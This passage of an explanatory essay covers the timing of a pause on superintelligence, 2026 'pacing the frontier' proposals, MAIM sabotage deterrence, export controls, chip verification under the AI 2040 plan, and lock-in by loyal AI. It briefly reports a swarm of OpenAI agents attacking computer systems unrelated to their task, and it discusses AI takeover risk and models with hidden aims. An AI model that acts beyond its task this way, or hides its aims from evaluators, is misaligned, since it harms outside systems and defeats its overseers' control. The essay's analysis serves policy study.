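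Bostrom replied that he does not claim this view is right all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also said that governments in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but said that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one.

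Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all, and another reader's calculation supports him by showing that even modest concern can greatly lengthen the best delay. It assumes that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. The average person's life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The delay grows so much because, when life expectancy is near its maximum, each extra year of delay changes it very little.

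Several readers also objected that superintelligence is not the only way to live longer. In his paper, Bostrom accepts that medicine could change the result. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. But the paper gives no estimate of how likely such an advance is. Bostrom replied to the readers that longevity research has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

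### What if safety does not improve steadily?

Research may go nowhere for years and then succeed suddenly. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for three years while researchers look for a method, and then drops to 5%. With Bostrom's figures, launching after three years gives about 1,237 expected years of life, compared with 1,120 for launching at once. But a developer who looked at the first year's results would see no progress, conclude that waiting was useless and launch. To get the right answer from the formula, the developer would have to predict the later progress.

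Nobody can measure the risk of AI takeover precisely. Greenblatt's estimates run from 7% to 75%, and over that range Bostrom's basic formula gives delays from zero to 13 years. The models are therefore more useful for comparing an early pause with a late one than for choosing a date.

### How a pause can go wrong

All these calculations assume that someone can delay superintelligence at will. Bostrom lists many ways a real attempt might fail. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects exempt from the rules. If chip production continued and doubled every year, developers would have four times as much computing power after a two-year pause, and progress might then be dangerously abrupt. Enforcement might also require oppressive surveillance.

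A pause might also never end. The people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and by the time they grew old, younger people with the same preference might have replaced them.

One commenter replied that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop work on algorithms and chips. They also saw no reason why controlling large data centres should lead to tyranny when controlling nuclear material has not. These are good answers to the claim that any pause must do harm, but anyone proposing a pause still has to consider the chance that it fails. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 11% if everyone observed it, but raise it to 30% if the work moved to careless developers. The pause would reduce the risk on average only if its chance of success were above about 53%.

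The risk that a pause will fail depends on who pauses. A leading company can slow down voluntarily without any new authority. Its pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, which keeps it from becoming permanent but also limits how long it can last. A government can enforce a longer delay across its own industry, but its rules are more likely to become permanent or to exempt the army. Bostrom thinks an international ban could avoid some of these problems but would be the hardest to lift.

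### What people proposed in 2026

Interest in slowing down grew quickly in 2026 as AI began to speed up AI research. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. The company had loosened its safety policy before then, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not believe the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown.

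Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for research on advanced AI, while letting everyone else do so. This rule would do more to stop one company from extending its lead than to slow the field, and Howard does not want a slowdown. He thinks the frontier would by definition stop advancing, but the second-best company could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier.

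On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet; Fortune (2026) describes the request as one for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. On the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

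In a September letter, New York legislators urged the companies to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders would verify (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down but not stopping. He had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, limiting the pace of progress across democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian ones.

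Amodei's view of timing is close to Bostrom's. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act for themselves or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers would have had little to study. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is strong for alignment research but weaker for defences that do not depend on studying AI, since a mask factory or a secure data centre begun in 2023 would have been useful by now.

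In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry set its own speed. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for restraint. A limit that applied equally to every company could help preserve that lead. Independent evaluators would partly answer this objection because they could report whether Anthropic kept its promises, but they would not decide how fast the industry should go.

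*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), a technology writer, notes that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days.

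Anthropic also postponed training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and planned to use the time to improve alignment and better protect its model weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and more than 100 staff moved to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The delay counts against Giansiracusa's prediction that nobody would slow down, but a six-week delay at one company is much less than an industry-wide pause.

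In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. If they cannot, short delays will leave most of the danger in place.

### What each delay could buy

The table applies two of the rates above to a system with a 20% risk. In the first risk column, safety improves at 10% a year. In the second, it follows Bostrom's scenario for a finished system, improving rapidly at first. The deaths are from all causes, at 170,000 a day.

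| Delay | Risk afterwards, steady progress | Risk afterwards, rapid early progress | Deaths during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 19.9% | 19.1% | 2.4 million |
| 6 weeks | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7 million |
| 60 to 90 days | 19.7% to 19.5% | 16.4% to 14.9% | 10 to 15 million |
| 1 year | 18.0% | 11.4% | 62 million |
| 2 years | 16.2% | 10.1% | 124 million |

Even the small gains could justify a delay. At the slower rate, six weeks would cut the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves about 20 million lives on average, against 7 million deaths during the delay. But these figures apply only if the whole world reaches superintelligence six weeks later. If rivals carry on, one company's delay may change the date very little, and both numbers would then be smaller.

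Anthropic's six weeks come before training, when there is no new system to examine, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. If auditing and retraining an existing model takes three weeks, the company could fit in two more rounds, whereas a 14-day wait would be too short for one. In six weeks it could also fix known security weaknesses, but it could not build the shielded data centres needed to keep out the most capable states.

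The proposed delay of 60 to 90 days is better timed, because it would begin once a new model existed. It would cover between half and four-fifths of the 3.6 months in which Bostrom expects the fastest progress, and leave time for three or four rounds of auditing and retraining. Evaluators could look for hidden aims before the model began to shape its successor. But a law would have to define "much stronger", or companies could avoid the delay by advancing in many small steps.

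Such a wait would slow a fast takeoff far more than a slow one. If each new generation of AI takes six months to build, a 90-day wait stretches that to nine months. If each takes one month, the same wait stretches that to four months, so five generations would take 20 months instead of five. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, they would take about seven months. The real slowdown would be smaller, since companies could keep using their older models for research while they waited.

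In Bostrom's scenario, a delay of one or two years could cut the risk by almost half. It would also allow time to finish the quickest physical defences, such as a stockpile of respirators, but not the slowest, such as air filters in most buildings.

The employees' letter would not directly delay AI development, but it could make a later delay possible, because governments cannot enforce a pause until they can check what happens inside data centres. The tools for this may take years to develop. If governments start work on them only when a test reveals a dangerous system, the tools will probably be ready too late.

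Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a single 90-day wait would use up less than half of that lead. Five such waits would total 15 months, and American companies would fall behind unless China slowed down as well.

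## How does timing affect deterrence and agreements between states?

A government that slows its own AI companies risks letting a rival overtake them, so a long delay requires holding the rival back too. The government could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects, deny it advanced chips, or agree with it on limits that both can check. Sabotage works only if someone notices the danger in time, chip controls may weaken over the years, and inspectors checking the agreed limits would need equipment that nobody has finished developing.

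### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that races for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that succeeded might find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces, and nobody could hold it to a promise not to. If the state instead lost control of its AI, its rivals would suffer too. Rivals therefore have a reason to interfere whether they expect the project to succeed or to go wrong.

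The attacks would escalate in steps. A rival might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or power stations, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The milder steps would give the leading state a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would behave like this anyway, and they want to make that behaviour more predictable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, recommends that governments discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

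The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear submarine can retaliate after its country has been hit, so it deters an attack even if the warning comes too late. Sabotage, however, has to happen before the rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### Can a rival act in time?

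A rival must notice the danger, decide what to do and carry out an attack before the leader is out of reach. If these steps take *N*, *D* and *A* weeks, and the leader is out of reach *W* weeks after AI research becomes fully automated, deterrence requires

*N* + *D* + *A* < *W*

Noticing that a rival's AI progress has sped up could easily take longer than deciding what to do or striking. METR's team needed 11 weeks to judge how much AI progress had sped up, even with Anthropic's internal data and help. A foreign intelligence service would have to steal such data, although it could start watching years earlier. Suppose the service takes 11 weeks to notice, its government takes 4 to decide, and its hackers take 3 to strike, for a total of 18 weeks. The table shows the time to spare if the leader gets out of reach only at the end of takeoff, or halfway through.

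| Length of takeoff | Out of reach at the end | Out of reach halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 12 weeks too late | 15 weeks too late |
| 4 months | 1 week too late | 9 weeks too late |
| 1 year | 34 weeks to spare | 8 weeks to spare |
| 5 years | More than 4 years to spare | About 2 years to spare |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that automated research might lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say this would take months to years, which they consider plenty of time. On the figures above, a year would be enough time to respond, but four months would not.

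One attack might not be enough to stop an AI project, because developers can go back to a saved copy of their model and repair damaged machines. A project that needs a year of work would still finish in two and a half years if a rival set it back two months at the end of every quarter. In a six-week takeoff, the rival would not get a second attempt.

A very slow takeoff gives states ample time to act against a rival but less reason to do so. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* points out that if China always stays close behind, the United States may never gain a decisive strategic advantage, so China would have little need to attack. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years is the case where China would probably both notice the danger and have something to fear.

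The date when advanced AI arrives affects deterrence separately from the speed of takeoff. Today's largest data centres are exposed to attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying them would add years to their construction. A country that expects automated research in 2027 has no time for that, but one that expects it in 2045 could put its machines underground or spread training across many sites. So MAIM works best if advanced AI comes early and takeoff is slow. Early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff, which makes that combination less likely.

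### Would the threat deter anyone?

Much of the published criticism concerns red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the main one. MIRI objects that this is about the latest point at which a rival could react, and that a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Events in 2026 support the second objection. AI took over research at Anthropic task by task, and the company and outside experts disagreed about whether it had crossed its own written threshold.

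Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. This is a fair answer about the wording of the threat, but it does not help a rival that cannot see what is happening, which is the main complaint in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a rival would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

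MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A government that believes it is racing for its survival may accept such losses. Its rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on cities or the wider economy, which would carry a much greater risk of war. MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where a rival can see more and has more time to respond.

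Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, raised the danger of war in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sums up their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure when the critical moment had come. Each would watch the other with growing suspicion, and a mistake could start a war.

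A short takeoff makes this problem worse. In the example above, a government that expects a six-week takeoff has to begin its 18-week response 12 weeks before automated research starts. If the evidence at that point gives a 20% chance that the rival is about to start, four in five such responses would target a rival that was not.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. They are right that fear of a rival's superintelligence would exist without MAIM, but a public doctrine of sabotage could make leaders readier to act on that fear. Mazarr instead proposes that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, backed by better intelligence, continued investment in AI and stronger defences at home. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger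 and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience over attempts to win the race or slow it.

Mazarr's plan depends on timing as much as MAIM does. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no country faces a sudden and total disadvantage. That would be a good reason for restraint if takeoff lasted ten years, but if it lasted only one, states would find a promise not to attack hardest to keep when it mattered.

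In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy question whether one country would gain an overwhelming lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. They also doubt that a victim of sabotage could reliably identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that sabotage stops a project even when the attacker is unknown.

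Delaney later assigned probabilities to the steps in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. If a takeoff of weeks cut the first figure to 30% because China noticed too late, that chance would fall to about 11%.

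He also points out that MAIM conflicts with other defences. Anyone who wants rivals to be able to see and disrupt an AI project should oppose the strongest security for it, including the standard designed to keep out the most capable states. But weak security also lets those states steal the model, which could shorten the lead that MAIM is supposed to make them fear.

### Do export controls work better on short timelines?

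A country can also hold back a rival by refusing to sell it AI chips. This quickly limits the AI that the rival's companies can train, but it also gives the rival a reason to make its own chips, which it has time to do over many years.

Suppose China would have half as much AI computing power as the United States if it could buy chips freely, and a tenth as much under strict controls, but the controls spur its chip industry enough to raise that share by 20% a year. China would return to half the US level after about nine years. On these assumptions, controls would help the United States if the decisive period came in 2027, make little difference if it came in 2035, and harm the United States if it came in 2045. If the share rose by only 10% a year, controls would remain useful until about 2043.

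Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that controls now have a large effect on China's chip supply. Huawei's output provides only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia's does, and Chinese factories cannot quickly replace the computing power that Chinese companies lost in November, when the United States restricted their access to foreign data centres.

The effect on models has been much smaller, since Chinese models still trail American ones by only about seven months. Chinese developers have made up for some of the missing chips by improving their methods, renting computing power abroad and learning from American work. But even a seven-month lag could be decisive in a fast takeoff, especially if the country behind also lacks the chips to run millions of AI researchers.

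It is less clear how much controls have sped up China's chip industry, because Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the strictest ones. In summer 2025, Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened chip, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. This suggests that looser controls would not make China give up on its own chips. The long-run drawback of controls is only the progress China would not have made without them.

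Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. If China's leaders see progress accelerating and conclude that the decisive years are near, tighter export controls could prompt a much larger effort than they did in 2022.

Export controls can destabilise Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a country that cannot follow the leader closely has more reason to sabotage it. The controls do most to preserve an American lead when timelines are short, which is also when China would have the least hope of catching up by other means.

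### *AI 2040* and its four principles

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes year by year how the United States and China might replace the race with an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Greenblatt's plan for international cooperation is a different proposal with the same name.

In an interview recorded in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave the plan's four principles:

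- Buy time by banning rapid, automated AI research, so that progress continues at a more ordinary pace.
- Make frontier research public, including training methods and the values that developers give their models, while keeping customers' conversations private.
- Let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that no small group controls the best AI.
- Make the progress reversible, so that neither side can profit from breaking the deal.

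AI would advance quickly even under the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes the two countries jointly raising a limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI roughly as able as the best human experts and use that AI to work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and the economy might double every year. If nobody had solved alignment by 2040, the pause could continue.

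Reversibility matters because chips accumulate during a pause. Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. In the simple model where progress depends equally on labour and experiments, and AI supplies the labour, ten times as many chips would provide ten times as much of both. A takeoff that would have taken a year would then take about five weeks, which is too short for the 18-week response.

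Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* shows that how much harm a failed deal could do depends on what the risk would have been without a deal. If a race were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add little to the risk. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented a very fast takeoff, a failed deal could make a catastrophe much more likely.

The scenario's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them coded permission to run. A rival could act much faster than under MAIM, and inspections would help it notice violations sooner. The rival's leaders would still have to decide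 whether a suspicious event was a violation, and acting on a false alarm could destroy equipment worth trillions of dollars.

### How long would verification take to build?

Neither government would trust the other's word, so the agreement depends on tracking chips. The United Nations scientific advisers' brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips are practical to monitor because frontier AI needs enormous numbers of them and large installations are hard to hide. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them.

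Inspectors would first take control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing ones through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. In the scenario, they would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move these chips to licensed sites, where devices would show each side what the other was doing without revealing everything on the machines.

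Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours reports that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. This is small compared with what companies spend on AI, so time is a tighter constraint than money. Negotiators could work on an agreement while engineers finished the devices, but installation and inspection would come afterwards.

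In the scenario, an American president chooses the deal in 2028 or 2029. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo in July 2026, his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, about the time of that choice. Under the group's November forecasts, which put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, takeoff would begin before the president's choice. Verification is a defence that takes time to develop, so a government that waits for a crisis before starting work on it will probably have to choose between an agreement it cannot check and no agreement. If automated research comes in 2035, this work could start several years from now and still finish in time.

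Later dates have a drawback, though, because verification is easiest while dangerous AI still needs a huge, visible site. As chips and algorithms improve, a model that needs a giant data centre today may eventually need only the kind of machines that a university owns. China's supply chain may also grow larger and more separate from the one that American inspectors know.

Inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips, which limits how long a deal could last. According to the scenario's calculations, a secret project with that many chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the AI Futures Project puts such a project's chance of success below 10%. Public research would help cheaters, who could copy published methods, but it would also help everyone else stay ahead of them.

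One reader objected that China might gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States. The agreement would also slow China's declared projects, so China would gain most from this if it expected to lose the race.

Political agreements also break down over time. Astral Codex Ten points to the American–Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. It concludes that the two countries in a pause agreement should get what they want from it within a decade or two. This conflicts with the permission to pause for as long as alignment takes, since the deal might collapse before researchers finish.

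### Would either government agree?

According to 80,000 Hours, the scenario's authors give a 5 to 20% chance to Plan A or something like it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the main obstacle to such a deal is relative power, which better monitoring devices would not settle. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like a way of keeping China down.

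Whether the United States should refuse a deal depends heavily on the risk of AI takeover. Suppose that, if AI did not take over, the United States would get 90% of the world's future resources from a race and 50% from a deal. On Lifland's estimates, the chance of avoiding takeover is 25% in a race and 72% under Plan A. The United States could then expect, on average, 22.5% of the resources from racing and 36% from the deal. Racing would be better only if its chance of avoiding takeover were above 40%. Many officials probably think that chance is far higher, which would make Friedman's objection decisive for them.

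The timing of advanced AI could change what each country stands to gain or lose from an agreement. If China had caught up with the United States by 2035 or 2045, as some forecasters expect, the United States would give up much less by accepting equality. An American lead makes an early deal more attractive to China but harder to justify to Americans.

Other critics think the plan leaves out too much politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains monitoring and mutual destruction in detail but not how the two countries would make decisions together. A reader of the announcement doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence to private companies, and thought it might take them over instead.

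Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. For example, it could require American companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. This could begin sooner because it wouldn't need foreign inspectors. It would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers build on American progress. But the less they depend on that progress, the more of its lead the United States would give up while waiting for China to respond.

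### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China took some small steps in 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House in September. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

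On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans in a prepared speech. The channel would let each country alert the other to serious incidents. In a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI, the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The speech gives only the US government's account of the plans.

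The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which covers far more than AI. Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

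On 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was the most specific promise, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Trump gave no details of the "minimum guardrails" mentioned in the headline of BigGo Finance's report on the summit (2026).

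An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which would help at any speed of takeoff, but it would not let either country see inside the other's data centres. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. That would start the slow technical work before the two countries settle the harder question of who should lead.

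The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

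## What balance of power could last after the transition?

Chip controls and an incident channel may shape the next few years of rivalry between the United States and China. The balance of power after the transition could last much longer, because whoever holds power then may also have the means to keep it.

An arrangement is in equilibrium here if no actor who could change it has a reason to. It doesn't have to be fair or popular. A prison is in equilibrium if the guards are content and the prisoners can't get out. The table shows four candidates and what might keep each one stable.

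| Arrangement | Who could change it | Why they might leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant power | The dominant power | It is already in charge |
| Several powers that deter one another | Any of the powers | An attack would cost more than it gained |
| Widely spread power with strong defence | A large coalition | Attacks mostly fail, and the allies might turn on one another afterwards |
| Formal human control, with real influence passing to AI | Governments and owners acting together | Any of them that acted alone would fall behind |

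### One dominant power

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it controls such things as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. It could contain many groups with different aims, as a liberal state does.

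Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He argues that human organisation has grown from bands to states to international bodies, and that some problems, such as arms races or a scramble for resources in space, may need a single authority to stop them. The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks, since empires have also broken up, which is partly why United Nations membership has grown from 51 to 193.

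The main danger is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. When a state ruins its economy today, its neighbours overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and reformers can point to places that are better run. All three depend on the state having neighbours, which a singleton does not have.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than the rest. Suppose AI lets a country with 20% of world output grow 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. If world output starts at 100, over ten years the country's output rises from 20 to about 276 and everyone else's from 80 to about 108, giving it 72% of the total. If the technology spreads after three years and all countries then grow at the same rate, its share stays at about 33%.

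The ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's combined output starts at one quarter and grows by a factor of about 1.26 (1.30/1.03) each year until the technology spreads.

| Years before the technology spreads | Leader's final share of world output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 96% |

The leader's growth rate matters as much as the delay. If its output grew 30% a year, a six-month head start would raise its share only from 20% to 22%. If its output doubled every month, the same head start would raise its share to 94%. These results depend on the assumed growth rates and date of spread.

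Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, tries to explain where such a gap in growth might come from. If two economies both grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares never change. But once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Growth may then keep accelerating. In the essay's simplest model, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ has this much after *t* years:

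*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Each economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows 6% in the first year, while the other has 40% and grows 4%. The larger bloc has 69% of world output after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16 and a half. Shortly after that, the formula makes its output infinite, so real growth would eventually have to level off. Davidson's argument requires growth to keep accelerating until output doubles every couple of years, and Davidson thinks that doubling within weeks may be physically possible.

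The model therefore derives dominance from a modest lead, but only under several assumptions:

- AI automates physical as well as intellectual work, and growth then accelerates. Most economists don't expect a large acceleration.
- The leader, alone or with allies, has more than half of world output. Otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it.
- The leader is willing to lose some output by restricting trade, since no country can make everything it needs.
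- It stops its technology from spreading.
- Nobody goes to war to stop it.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. To account for more than half, it would have to gain a great deal or act with its allies, since together they already produce that much. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison makes sense only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times a quarter is 200%. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a share of about 73%.

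Davidson is least sure that the US could keep the technology from spreading. American companies would have the best AI, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. The companies would compete to sell their AI's services to, say, a German manufacturer, which would use them to build robots in Germany. Each generation of robots would then build the next one there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that made American companies richer. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might block them, as might an alliance of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states.

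In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter expected much less diffusion. The commenter argued that humans might be unable to copy machines designed by a superintelligence, and that a leader six months ahead would use that lead to hold its rivals back. Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI of their own to do the copying. Either could be right, depending on how fast takeoff is.

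Even a very large lead might be temporary. As the leader approached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the others would catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took most of the rest could stay far richer than everyone else permanently. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, and its rivals would have strong reasons to resist.

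Davidson also thinks it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. To overtake it, a company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion, but Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later raised the company's chances somewhat, because software improvements before the physical build-up might make much faster doubling possible, but he would still bet against it.

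### Could a dominant power last for ever?

Regimes have usually ended because their rulers died, their successors had different goals, or rivals and rebels overthrew them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these causes. An institution could preserve its founders' values in digital minds that do not age, and consult those minds whenever a rule was unclear. It could compare many copies of each mind and repair any that had changed. Loyal AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, so there would be no human army to mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

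Keeping several copies of its instructions can make an institution much more likely to last. To have even odds of lasting a million years, an institution can have no more than about a one in 1.4 million chance of failing each year. Suppose it keeps eleven copies, each with a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and restores them all to the majority version at the end of every year. If the copies fail independently, the chance that most of them are corrupted in the same year is only about one in two billion.

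But copies of the same mind may not fail independently. If all eleven misunderstand the founders in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. If some shared flaw had a 0.1% chance of bringing the institution down each year, the institution would have an even chance of surviving for about 700 years, which is far short of a million. The case for extreme lock-in therefore depends mainly on how well AI could find mistakes it shares with its copies.

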